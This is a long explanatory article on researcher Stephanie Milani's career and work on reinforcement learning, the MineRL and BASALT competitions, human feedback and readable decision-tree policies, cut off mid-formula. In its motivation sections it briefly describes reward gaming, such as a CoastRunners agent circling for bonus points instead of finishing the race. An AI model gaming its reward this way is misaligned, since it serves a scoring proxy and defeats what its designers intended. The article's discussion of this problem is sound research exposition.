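# Stephanie Milani: her career and her research on reinforcement learning and human feedback

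## Education, posts and stated reasons for working on AI safety

Stephanie Milani is a machine learning researcher who works on AI agents that learn from people and make decisions people can follow. She received her PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 under Fei Fang and then moved to New York University. She co-organised the MineRL competitions, in which research teams train agents to act in the video game Minecraft. Much of her other research concerns decision rules that a person can read, and how people judge and use AI agents. Nearly all of her research is joint work.

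### Reinforcement learning and its vocabulary

Most of Milani's research is on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward. The agent can be a robot, a character in a game or a phone app. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, includes the fairly simple example of HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks to people. At each decision time $t$, the app observes a state $S_t$, which may include the time of day, the weather and how active the person has been lately. It then takes an action $A_t$, either sending a suggestion or sending nothing. The result is scored by a number called the reward, $R_t$, which could be the person's step count over the next half hour.

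The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The reward function is the formula that scores the agent's behaviour during training. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

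An agent has no incentive to account for anything its designers leave out of the reward function. Suppose they reward HeartSteps for steps taken in the next half hour and set $\gamma$ close to zero. The app may well learn to prompt people at every opportunity. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* warns that too many prompts burden people and drive them away, so the policy would score well but fail at the app's purpose of keeping people active in the long term.

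Learning from human feedback is one response to this problem. Instead of writing a reward function by hand, designers train the agent on evidence of what people want, such as recordings of a person doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts is better. Taylor points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that ordinary reinforcement learning also depends on people, who define the reward functions, choose which problems to tackle and decide whether to deploy the result. The open question is whether a formula or a set of examples and judgements better expresses what people want.

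A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches a decision. Most modern policies are neural networks, large arrays of numbers adjusted during training, and people cannot tell why the agent acted as it did by looking at those numbers. An interpretable policy for HeartSteps might be a short rule: if it is raining, send nothing; otherwise, if the person has been sitting for two hours, send a suggestion.

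### From Baltimore County to Carnegie Mellon

Milani was introduced to computing at a robotics camp for girls in middle school, moved away from it in high school, and returned to it at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). "I knew instantly computer science was what I wanted to be doing," she said in *Stephanie Milani named Newman Civic Fellow for expanding access to computer science*, an April 2018 article from UMBC's news service. The fellowship recognised her teaching work. She had set up Creative Coders, a programme that introduced middle school pupils to computer science through game development, with fellow student Maxwell Poole and computer science professor Marie desJardins. She graduated in 2019 with a B.S. in computer science and a B.A. in psychology.

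In her CV, last updated in October 2024, Milani (2024) lists an internship in a neurobiology department from 2014 to 2016, followed by summer research at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, with Christoph Mertz in 2017 and with Katia Sycara in 2018–2019. The work with Sycara is the first that clearly resembles her later research. Sycara's lab was studying how social robots might reason about norms, the written and unwritten rules of acceptable behaviour. In an undergraduate interview with UMBC, Milani said she had noticed that few people had tried to bring norms into reinforcement learning, a field that already interested her partly because of its roots in psychology. Her project was a framework that would let a robot learn its task while taking account of human values and preferences.

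In 2019, Milani, Nicholay Topin and Sycara presented "penalty-modified" Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical models of states, actions and rewards described above) as an efficient way to incorporate norms. The same year, Huao Li, Milani, Sycara and two others studied how people in different cultures perceive the normative behaviour of household robots. Penalties for breaking a norm are useful only if someone can write the norm down, and it is hard to write one version for everybody when the norm varies between cultures. Her later research on feedback starts from much the same difficulty.

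Milani entered Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department in 2019 and earned a master's degree in machine learning research in 2021 while working toward her doctorate. Her advisor, Fei Fang, combines machine learning with game theory and applies both to security, sustainability and transport, according to Aspen Digital's *Fei Fang*. Some of Milani's early doctoral papers are in this area, including a 2020 paper with Fang and others on how defenders of a computer network can use deception against attackers.

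Milani interned at Microsoft Research twice. In 2021 she worked at its Cambridge laboratory with Katja Hofmann, a co-author of her studies of how people judge video game characters, and in 2022 she worked in Montreal with Geoffrey Gordon. Hofmann and Gordon both joined her thesis committee. Besides Fang, the other members were Hong Shen, who worked with her on a mental health training tool, and Oriol Vinyals, who had co-written the retrospective on the first MineRL competition.

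### The thesis and the case for "human-centred" agents

*Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* lists Milani's dissertation, *Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, with the date 2025. The School of Computer Science gave it an honourable mention in its Distinguished Dissertation Award. Milani used the same phrase for a talk at NYU on 25 February 2026, and the abstract in the notice for NYU Courant's *CILVR Seminar* (2026) briefly explains what she means by it.

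She predicts that AI agents will soon be as common as smartphones. Because they will make chains of connected decisions that affect people's lives, in areas such as healthcare and education, she argues that developers must build agents that work in human surroundings and adapt to them. She offers algorithms that learn transparent policies, the rules an agent uses to make decisions. She proposes setting the agent's objective with methods from human-centred design, which start from the needs of the people who will use a product, and gives an example from mental health. Some objectives are hard to state precisely even after careful consultation with users, so for these she turns to learning from human feedback, with a benchmark on which researchers can test it.

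Milani's argument is mainly about where reinforcement learning goes wrong outside the laboratory. The rules and score of a board game are given, but a researcher building decision support for a clinic has to find out what counts as a good outcome and give the clinician reasons to rely on the advice. Milani claims that these tasks are part of the technical problem and that researchers shouldn't leave them until after training. She calls her framework "promising", which seems appropriate because she and her colleagues have mostly tested its parts one at a time.

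### Posts and honours

In February 2026, Milani described herself on her website as an Assistant Professor/Faculty Fellow at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, working with Rajesh Ranganath and Sumit Chopra. She has the same title in the notice for her talk that month. She also announced on her website that she would join the Computer Science Department at Johns Hopkins University as an Assistant Professor in 2026, but she did not give a more specific starting date.

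Besides the dissertation prize, her main honours are awards for early-career researchers. In 2024, UC San Diego, the University of Chicago and Stanford named her a Rising Star in Data Science, one of around 30 graduating doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers across North America. In 2025, MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, chose her as one of 38 Rising Stars in Machine Learning and Systems from more than 150 applicants (MLCommons, 2025).

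### Her public statements on AI risk

Milani has said little in public about AI risk itself. Her most direct statement is a short profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that opposes the development of AI posing large-scale risks to humanity. The Institute runs a community for researchers concerned with existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that would end or permanently cripple human civilisation. According to the Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, researchers apply to join and can use their membership to present their work and seek travel support. Membership does not commit them to the Institute's positions.

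The Future of Life Institute's profile, *Stephanie Milani*, consists of her answers to two questions: why she cares about existential safety and how her research relates to it. The profile is undated, but she probably wrote it between 2023 and 2025, because it lists her at Carnegie Mellon and mentions a dataset that she and her colleagues published in 2023.

Milani thinks it matters that AI systems are aligned with human values and interests because they may surpass human performance and will act in the physical world as well as on screens. She thinks this is hard because those values are "complex, diverse, and often conflicting". Any formula for complex values will leave something out, and a formula that suits one person will fail another whose values differ. Conflict is a worse problem, since even a perfect description of what everybody wants would not settle whose wishes should prevail.

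She then names interpretability as a second "critical aspect" of existential safety, saying that people must remain able to understand and audit how systems make decisions as those systems become more complex. She does not spell out her reasoning, but a familiar argument is that two policies can behave identically in every situation tested and differ in one the testers did not think of. More testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, whereas someone who can read the policy may spot the bad rule before the situation arises. Oddly, when she discusses her own research later in the profile, she bases her case on human feedback and mentions interpretability only in the last line, as something she works on "separately".

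Milani argues that reward functions fixed in advance can lead to misaligned behaviour once the environment becomes more complex, whereas an agent that learns directly from demonstrations and feedback can come closer to what people intend. She also argues that many real tasks have open-ended goals that nobody knows how to define mathematically. Her example is BASALT, a MineRL competition and dataset built around Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe in words but hard to score with a formula. For instance, most people can tell whether a house fits the style of a village, but very few could write a function that measures it.

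The argument is persuasive for tasks of this kind, because people recognise success when they see it. It is weaker against the difficulties that Milani raises at the start of the same profile. When people disagree, their feedback conflicts, and somebody has to decide how to weigh it. Feedback also depends on judges being able to tell good work from bad, which becomes doubtful when systems outperform them. Many methods also use people's comparisons to fit a reward function and then train the agent on it, so the old problem can return in the learned reward. Milani does not address these objections in the profile, but her claim is compatible with them. She claims only an improvement over fixed rewards, saying that learning from people can produce systems that "better understand and align with human intentions".

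The abstract of her NYU talk doesn't mention catastrophe and focuses instead on what is at stake for patients and students. On her website she gives her "ultimate goal" as practical agents that learn from feedback and "complement and augment human abilities". When she writes about alignment in her research, she usually means how well an agent fits the particular people it serves. For instance, *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues, fits readable policies to people's preferences during training. Not every paper should be read as an extension of the existential argument, but the profile is still relevant to her research, since nearly all of her work involves feedback and readable decisions.

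Milani's only listed AI policy work is on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. In her 2024 CV, she writes that she takes part in one or more of the code's working groups, but she does not name them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, there were four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the identification of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and the governance of those risks. Eligible participants could choose one or more groups, according to the European Commission.

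Nearly 1,000 people attended the code's opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, and Milani lists herself only as a participant. The final text, which is voluntary, came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits it to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

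## The MineRL competitions and the BASALT benchmark

Milani helped organise the MineRL contests, which are set in Minecraft, a game with a large, randomly generated world of blocks that players can dig up and turn into tools or buildings. William Guss led the first contest in 2019, and his co-organisers included Milani, Nicholay Topin and Brandon Houghton. From 2019 to 2021 the goal was to obtain a diamond, which a computer can easily check. In 2021 the group added a second contest, BASALT, whose tasks need human judges.

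### The diamond contests, 2019 to 2021

To get a diamond, a player has to chop down a tree, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. The agent earned a reward the first time it reached each milestone in an attempt. In the 2020 and 2021 contests, the rewards rose from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond.

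The organisers wanted methods that learn from little experience. Famous game-playing systems of the time had needed so much simulated play that few laboratories could reproduce them. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 2019 rules encouraged learning from less play. Teams received a large set of recordings of people playing. In the final round they submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it from random weights for six days, with at most 8 million frames of play (about 110 hours). The organisers also altered the action space and changed the game's textures, the images that cover its blocks, to a set that no team had seen, so an agent that had only memorised what a tree looks like would fail.

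More than 1,000 people registered and teams made 662 submissions, but no agent obtained a diamond. The best agent, from team CDS, reached the second-to-last prerequisite. The top four teams all used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into stages and learns a policy for each. Seven of the top nine used the human recordings, and all nine reduced the number of actions available to the agent. The runner-up, mc_rl, learned entirely from the recordings, with no practice in the game, and scored 42.41 to CDS's 61.61. The ninth-placed team, which used no human data, scored 7.87. These teams differed in many other ways, but the gap suggests that demonstrations are valuable when practice is scarce.

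Reducing the set of actions also let teams build in their own knowledge of Minecraft, so for 2020 the organisers disguised the actions and inventory readings as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). Several teams responded by grouping the recorded human actions into clusters and having the agent choose among those. Again nobody got a diamond. The organisers later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules, which left a top score of 39.55.

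In 2021 the organisers kept the restricted contest and added an open track that allowed almost any method. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports the first diamonds in the series, all in the open track. The winning agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts. Its designers had picked 20 useful actions by hand, written a more elaborate reward function and trained the agent on about 2.5 billion frames, roughly 300 times the restricted contest's budget. The runner-up scripted nearly everything except chopping trees and found a diamond in 10% of attempts. Milani contributed equally to the paper with Anssi Kanervisto, who had competed in 2019 and 2020 and was now an organiser.

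Kanervisto and colleagues convincingly explain the difference between the tracks. An agent needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per attempt, so it gets very little practice, but a programmer can handle the step with a single if-then statement. Finding and chopping a tree is hard to program and easier to learn. Scripts and learning were also good at different parts of the task in BASALT.

Later systems obtained diamonds with much more data or an easier version of the game. In 2022 OpenAI released VPT, a neural network trained on Minecraft videos, and one version of it found diamonds in about 20% of attempts. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its training at about 2,000 hours of labelled human play and 230,000 hours of practice. DreamerV3 needed only about 1,400 hours of practice, but with simplified controls and a hand-designed reward. Ryu and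 colleagues' own agent, Mirror, finds a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long attempts when it learns from recordings with the players' keystrokes. Without keystrokes or rewards, it finds no diamonds but makes an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of attempts after 10 million frames of practice. That amount of practice is close to the old contest's limit, but Mirror starts with a video model already trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage, and the 2019 rules barred pretrained models.

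### Four tasks without a reward function

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Rohin Shah was first author of the proposal and of the paper on the first contest, and Milani co-authored both. She uses BASALT as her main example when arguing that human feedback matters for safety.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a well-known failure. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. They argue that training treats a reward function as the last word on what to do in every situation, when it is really just imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. BASALT therefore has no reward function. Its tasks are short descriptions in English:

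- **FindCave:** find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- **MakeWaterfall:** build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a "scenic picture" of it. Ending the attempt counts as taking the picture.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, again without doing any harm, and then show it off from all sides.

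Researchers call tasks like these fuzzy. A program could count the animals in a pen fairly easily, but it is much harder to write one that recognises a beautiful waterfall or lists every way of harming a village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task and let teams use any method. They reran the finalists' training code with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

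### How the judges' choices become scores

A judge reads the task description, watches videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and picks the better one or declares a draw. Comparing two agents is easier than grading one, because it is unclear what score an agent should get for building half an animal pen.

The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each competitor's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises an agent's rating and lowers its opponent's. The change is bigger if the result is surprising or the agent has been in few comparisons so far.

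Ratings on different tasks can have very different spreads, so the organisers normalised them before averaging. If an agent's rating on a task is $x$, its score is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task.

Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 28, 25 and 22 for waterfalls. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 3, so they score 1, 0 and −1. For houses their ratings are 24.8, 25 and 25.2, practically a tie, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. If the organisers divided by 0.2, A would score −1 and C 1, and C's negligible lead in houses would cancel out A's large lead in waterfalls. Dividing by 1 instead gives A −0.2 and C 0.2 for houses. A then averages 0.4 over the two tasks and C −0.4, which is a much fairer summary.

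The scores show only how an agent compares with the others in the same contest, so a 0.7 in 2021 and a 0.7 in 2022 can reflect quite different levels of skill.

### Did learning from feedback win?

The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks would push teams towards general methods and away from scripts written for each task. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, scored 0.67 with a hand-designed controller that switched between learned and scripted behaviours, guided by an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. It won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. The runner-up, obsidian, used the same imitation-learning algorithm for every task and scored 0.61. Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three.

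None of those three teams used live human feedback. NotYourRL, in third place, came closest by training a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips people would prefer, and then training an agent on the predicted rewards. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but the agent did not visibly improve, and the team left the reward model out of its final entry.

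No human had judged the clips, so the result is weaker evidence against human feedback than it may seem. The team was short of time and labelled the clips with simple rules: a human player's clip beats an agent's, an agent's beats a random player's, and a later clip beats an earlier one. A model can do well on such labels by learning to recognise competent play in general, without learning anything about what makes a good waterfall. The result does show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness if the comparisons are too easy. The team thought human judgements would probably have helped.

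The 2022 contest was a more direct test. Milani was first author of the paper on it, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). Teams could now start from VPT, so their agents could already move around the world, and the stated aim was to refine that ability with human feedback. The organisers provided a baseline made by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in human demonstrations. They also ran the same tasks with two expert players and with an agent that pressed keys at random. The scores of some entrants were as follows.

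| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
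| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(Milani and colleagues give GoUp 2.09 in their text, but the four task scores in their table average 0.73.)

GoUp won clearly, though it was far behind both humans. A version of VPT moved the agent around until a trained detector identified a cave, an animal or flat ground, and then a script took over. For houses, the script built pillars, walls and a door in a fixed sequence. The same combination had worked in the open diamond track, with learning for perception and movement and code for the rare, exact steps.

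KAIROS and KABasalt followed the contest's aim most closely, since both tried to learn a reward function from people's comparisons. Both finished below the cloning baseline, but by margins too small to mean much. KAIROS had won in 2021 with a hand-designed controller and came ninth when it switched to learning from preferences.

So a team that wanted to win BASALT did better to write scripts than to work on human feedback, but this doesn't show that human feedback is a poor way to teach fuzzy tasks. The teams had only a few months, and KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software. GoUp also relied heavily on human input, including more than 25,000 images that its members labelled by hand. Its house-building script is useless for any other task, whereas a working feedback method could in principle learn a fifth task from new human judgements.

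The organisers acknowledged the problem but did not ban scripts, because the diamond contests had shown how much work it takes to police such a ban. Instead, they allowed everything and gave separate prizes for research. Each of five advisers, including Milani's supervisor Fei Fang, awarded $1,000 to the approach they found most valuable, whatever its score. UniTeam and KABasalt got two votes each and KAIROS got one. For future contests, Milani and colleagues recommend offering a varied set of baselines, so that teams have working examples of the methods the organisers want to see. This seems sensible, since the only baseline in 2022 was behavioural cloning and much of the difficulty was in the engineering, but it would not change how entries are scored.

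### The BEDD dataset

In 2023 Milani, Kanervisto, Shah, Houghton and two others released the material behind the 2022 contest so that researchers could keep using the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections. One holds 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million images each paired with the action the player took. The other holds 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, made by 65 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The agents were 13 contest entries, the baseline, the random agent and the two human experts.

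The demonstrations are training data for imitation learning, and the comparisons provide a ready-made leaderboard. Researchers can run a new agent in the same test worlds and have people compare its videos with the stored ones, without paying to judge all the older agents again. The original round of judging cost nearly $15,000. Researchers can also use the comparisons to train reward models or automatic judges, although the benchmark's rules still require human judges for the final result.

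The judges chose a winner, wrote down their reasons, and answered detailed questions, such as which player had picked the better location or seemed more human-like (Milani has also studied human-likeness in game navigation). These answers make the scores easier to interpret. For example, GoUp's script created waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, a step that a programmer can specify, but judges rated it well below them on the location and the picture, which are harder to define.

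BEDD counts 95% of the demonstrations as successes, meaning only that the player ended the attempt deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. Nobody checked all the videos, and in 67 of them one player finds a cave and then carries on exploring. The two human experts co-wrote the paper, so they knew the tasks unusually well, and two people are a small sample of human skill. The instructions are only in English, and the organisers did not record the judges' backgrounds, so researchers cannot use the data to study whether different groups disagree about what makes a good house. Milani and colleagues also warn that researchers may tune their methods to these four tasks and mistake the result for general progress.

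### How newer agents do on the tasks

Researchers still use the BASALT tasks and demonstrations. Ryu and colleagues at MIT trained Mirror partly on the demonstrations and tested it on all four tasks in October 2026. Mirror has a video model that predicts what a competent player would see next and a second model that selects the key presses to produce it. The second model learns by trial and error in the game, with no reward function and no record of the demonstrators' keystrokes. An alternative version also learns from keystrokes. The researchers compared both versions with the 2022 entrants and with people. *PLAICraft*, a Minecraft dataset from 2025, has its own recordings, but its paper cites BEDD as earlier work on evaluation.

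| Task | Mirror, no keystrokes | Mirror, with keystrokes | UniTeam (2022) | GoUp (2022) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror is almost as good as people at finding caves, and Ryu and colleagues believe it is the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. None of the learning-based agents in their comparison, including four recent models that take instructions in words, completed a pen or a house. GoUp's scripts from 2022 were still the best on both tasks. The percentages appear to come from 11 attempts per task, the number of test worlds that BEDD lists. If so, the two versions of Mirror differ by one attempt on caves and one on waterfalls.

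Mirror's results support learning from demonstrations, which is one form of human feedback. They are not direct evidence about learning from comparisons, which KAIROS and KABasalt tried in 2022. The success rates are also a different measure from the 2022 scores. Ryu and colleagues report a 91% success rate for GoUp on the house task, close to the 100% for people, but GoUp scored 1.11 on that task in the judges' 2022 comparisons, well below the human experts' 2.28 and 2.34.

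## Reinforcement learning policies that people can read

The BASALT judges did not score readability, but a programmer could read GoUp's house-building script and work out what the agent would do. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, and Milani considers people's ability to audit an agent's decisions part of making AI safe. Since 2021 she and her colleagues have published several algorithms for training agents whose decisions people can follow. Fei Fang co-wrote all of the papers on these algorithms, and Nicholay Topin, Milani's fellow MineRL organiser, co-wrote most of them.

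### What an explanation can cover

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Milani, Topin, Manuela Veloso and Fang, sorts 49 papers by what each method explains.

Feature-importance methods explain a single action by the details of the situation that led to it. For instance, they might show that HeartSteps sent a suggestion because the person had been sitting for two hours. Learning-process methods explain behaviour through the agent's training or objectives, for example by splitting the reward into parts and showing how much each part favours an action. Policy-level methods summarise what the agent does over a long period, perhaps with a few revealing episodes or a diagram of the stages it goes through.

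Milani's own algorithms belong to the feature-importance group, which includes decision trees. Some methods in this group train a readable policy to choose the agent's actions, while others use a neural network to choose them and generate an explanation afterwards. Milani and colleagues warn that these later explanations can be plausible but unrelated to how the agent decided, leading people to trust it without good reason. A readable policy avoids this problem because people can read the same policy that chooses the actions.

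That doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Only 12 of the 49 papers included a study with users. The survey recommends such a study for any new form of explanation. It also recommends testing whether an explanation is useful and accurate, since people may wrongly believe that it is. Decision trees are not a new form, so the advice does not strictly apply to most of Milani's algorithms, but it is a reasonable standard for judging them.

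### Learning a tree by asking questions

A neural network learns through many tiny adjustments to its weights, but a decision tree can't learn this way because it either contains a particular test or doesn't. VIPER, a widely used method from 2018, therefore trains a neural network first and then fits a tree that imitates it. The tree may be needlessly large, or perform badly if the network's behaviour is hard to express as a tree.

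In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) changed the Markov decision process (MDP), the problem that the agent has to solve. They hid the real state from the policy and gave it a lower and an upper bound on each feature of the state, along with information-gathering actions that tighten those bounds.

Suppose HeartSteps uses two features, both scaled from 0 to 1: sitting time, where 1 means four hours, and the chance of rain. The true values are 0.7 and 0.2, but the policy starts with only the bounds 0 and 1 for each. It first tests whether sitting time is at most 0.5. It isn't, so the bounds on sitting time become 0.5 and 1. The policy then tests whether the chance of rain is at most 0.5. It is, so those bounds become 0 and 0.5. The policy then takes an ordinary action, sending a suggestion, after which all the bounds reset for the next decision.

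If the current bounds on a feature are $l$ and $u$, the agent picks a number $v$ between 0 and 1 and compares the feature with

$$l + v(u - l)$$

A second test of sitting time with $v = 0.5$ would therefore use the threshold 0.75. The agent receives a small penalty for each test, which encourages it to use few tests.

Because the policy receives only the bounds, it must act identically in any two situations where the tests have given the same answers. A decision tree works the same way, with tests as its branches and ordinary actions as its leaves. To draw the tree, a program feeds the widest bounds into the trained network, records its choice, and follows both possible answers to every test until it reaches ordinary actions. The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, so it can replace the network. During training, a separate network that estimates future rewards may use the real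 state, but it is not part of the final policy.

Topin and colleagues compared their method, CUSTARD, with VIPER on three small problems. In PrereqWorld, where an agent makes items that require other items, CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4, against about 6 for VIPER, with nearly the same reward. In PotholeWorld, an agent drives along a road with one slow, safe lane and two faster lanes with potholes. The best version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 out of 50, and VIPER earned 46.3. CUSTARD also did better when the researchers limited the depth of the tree. If the tree was too small to record where the potholes were, CUSTARD used the safe lane, whereas VIPER was still trained to imitate an expert whose policy did not fit in the tree.

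But the best version estimated rewards from similar past experiences instead of using a neural network. A version based on PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, earned 45.4 in PotholeWorld, roughly what an agent earns by never leaving the safe lane. This is disappointing because the method was meant to let researchers train trees with neural networks.

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) later reported a more general difficulty. They tried the approach on seven tiny classification problems, each with 16 data points and two features. A tree of depth two could classify every point correctly, but neither PPO nor a related algorithm consistently found the best tree. The policy has to choose well without seeing the real state or remembering earlier steps, and how to train such policies is still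 an open problem. Kohler and colleagues traced the failures mainly to errors in how neural networks approximate the policy or its expected rewards. They found an efficient exact method for classification, but it does not cover tasks in which an agent acts over time.

These results are consistent with the equivalence between policies and trees, because any policy that CUSTARD learns is still a tree, though not necessarily a good one. Topin and colleagues did not test whether people understood the trees. They argue that a person can take in a small enough tree all at once, which is plausible at depth 4, but the high-scoring PotholeWorld trees had an average depth of almost 10, and a tree that deep can have hundreds of leaves.

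### Trees for a team

Training is already difficult when several agents learn at once, and rewriting the problem would make it harder. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore returned to imitation in *MAVIPER*. Zhicheng Zhang, then at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and later one of Fang's doctoral students, contributed equally with Milani.

VIPER lets the current tree act, records what the neural expert would have done in each state, and trains a new tree on the growing collection. It gives a state $s$ more weight if a mistake there would be costly:

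$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expert's expected total reward from that state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if it first takes action $a$. If $V(s)$ is 10 and $Q(s,a)$ for the worst action is 2, the weight is 8. If every action is equally good, the weight is 0.

The simplest extension to teams, called IVIPER, grows each agent's tree separately, as if its teammates were neural experts. But the teammates will also be small trees, which have to leave things out, and they may all leave out the same thing. In one test, two defenders guarded two targets from an adversary that did not know which target was real. Both IVIPER defenders mostly attended to the real target, which left the decoy exposed and gave the adversary a clue about which was real.

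MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before it extends one agent's tree, it fits provisional trees to predict how the other agents will act once their trees are finished. It then discards recorded situations in which too few of the agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates act wrongly. It also changes the weights to reflect how much an agent's mistake would matter across the many actions its teammates might take.

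The MAVIPER defenders usually divided their attention between the two targets. Against a range of adversaries, their success rate was 0.77, compared with 0.33 for IVIPER. MAVIPER also did better when three agents had to spread out over three targets. The gain was smaller in a chase between two predators and two prey, where it clearly beat IVIPER in only two of the settings. When a single agent switched from its neural policy to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6, its team kept at least 75% of its performance in every environment.

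Milani and colleagues limited the trees to depth 6 because small trees are considered interpretable, but they did not check this with people. A tree of that depth can have 63 tests and 64 leaves, and predicting what a team of three will do requires combining three trees. The tree printed in the paper has a depth of two. In 2025 Rex Chen, Milani, Zhang and two others published a successor, HYDRAVIPER, which they also tried on traffic signals. According to the abstract on Zhang's website, it matches the best earlier methods in a fraction of the running time.

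### LICORICE: deciding through named concepts

A tree is readable only if its inputs are. Most people can understand a test on sitting time but learn very little from a test on the brightness of one pixel, and many agents receive only images as input. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a neural network base its decisions only on named features. Zhuorui Ye, a visiting intern at Carnegie Mellon, and Milani were joint first authors, and Geoffrey Gordon and Fang were co-authors. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

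They write the policy as

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

where $g$ turns the state $s$ into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into an action. In DoorKey, one of their five test games, an agent has to get through a locked door on a small grid. The first part, $g$, reads 12 concepts from the picture, such as the position of the key and whether the door is open. The second part, $f$, receives only those 12 values and picks a move.

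The policy is only partly readable because $f$ is itself a small neural network. A person can see which facts a decision depends on but not the rule that combines them, whereas a decision tree shows both.

To learn $g$, the agent needs states labeled with their correct concepts. An earlier method, CPM, requires a label for every state the agent meets in training, which came to between 1 million and 15 million labels in these games. LICORICE reduces the number to between 300 and 5,000 by labeling states over several rounds and choosing carefully which ones to label.

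For DoorKey it has 300 labels, which it divides into two rounds of 150. In each round:

1. The current agent plays the game, and the algorithm keeps each state with a probability of 10% until it has 1,500 candidates.
2. Five separate concept models predict the concepts in each candidate. The algorithm requests labels for the 20 states on which they disagree most, retrains the models, and repeats until it has used up the round's labels.
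3. The algorithm trains $g$ on all the labels so far. It then freezes $g$ and trains $f$ by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The rounds matter because a beginner and a skilled player see different things. An untrained agent rarely gets through the door, so if it used all its labels at the start it would learn little about the other side. Skipping most states matters because consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, and labelling ten of them teaches the model hardly more than labelling one. (Researchers call this decorrelating the samples.)

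For concepts with a fixed set of possible values, the disagreement score of a state is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_i(s) = c]$$

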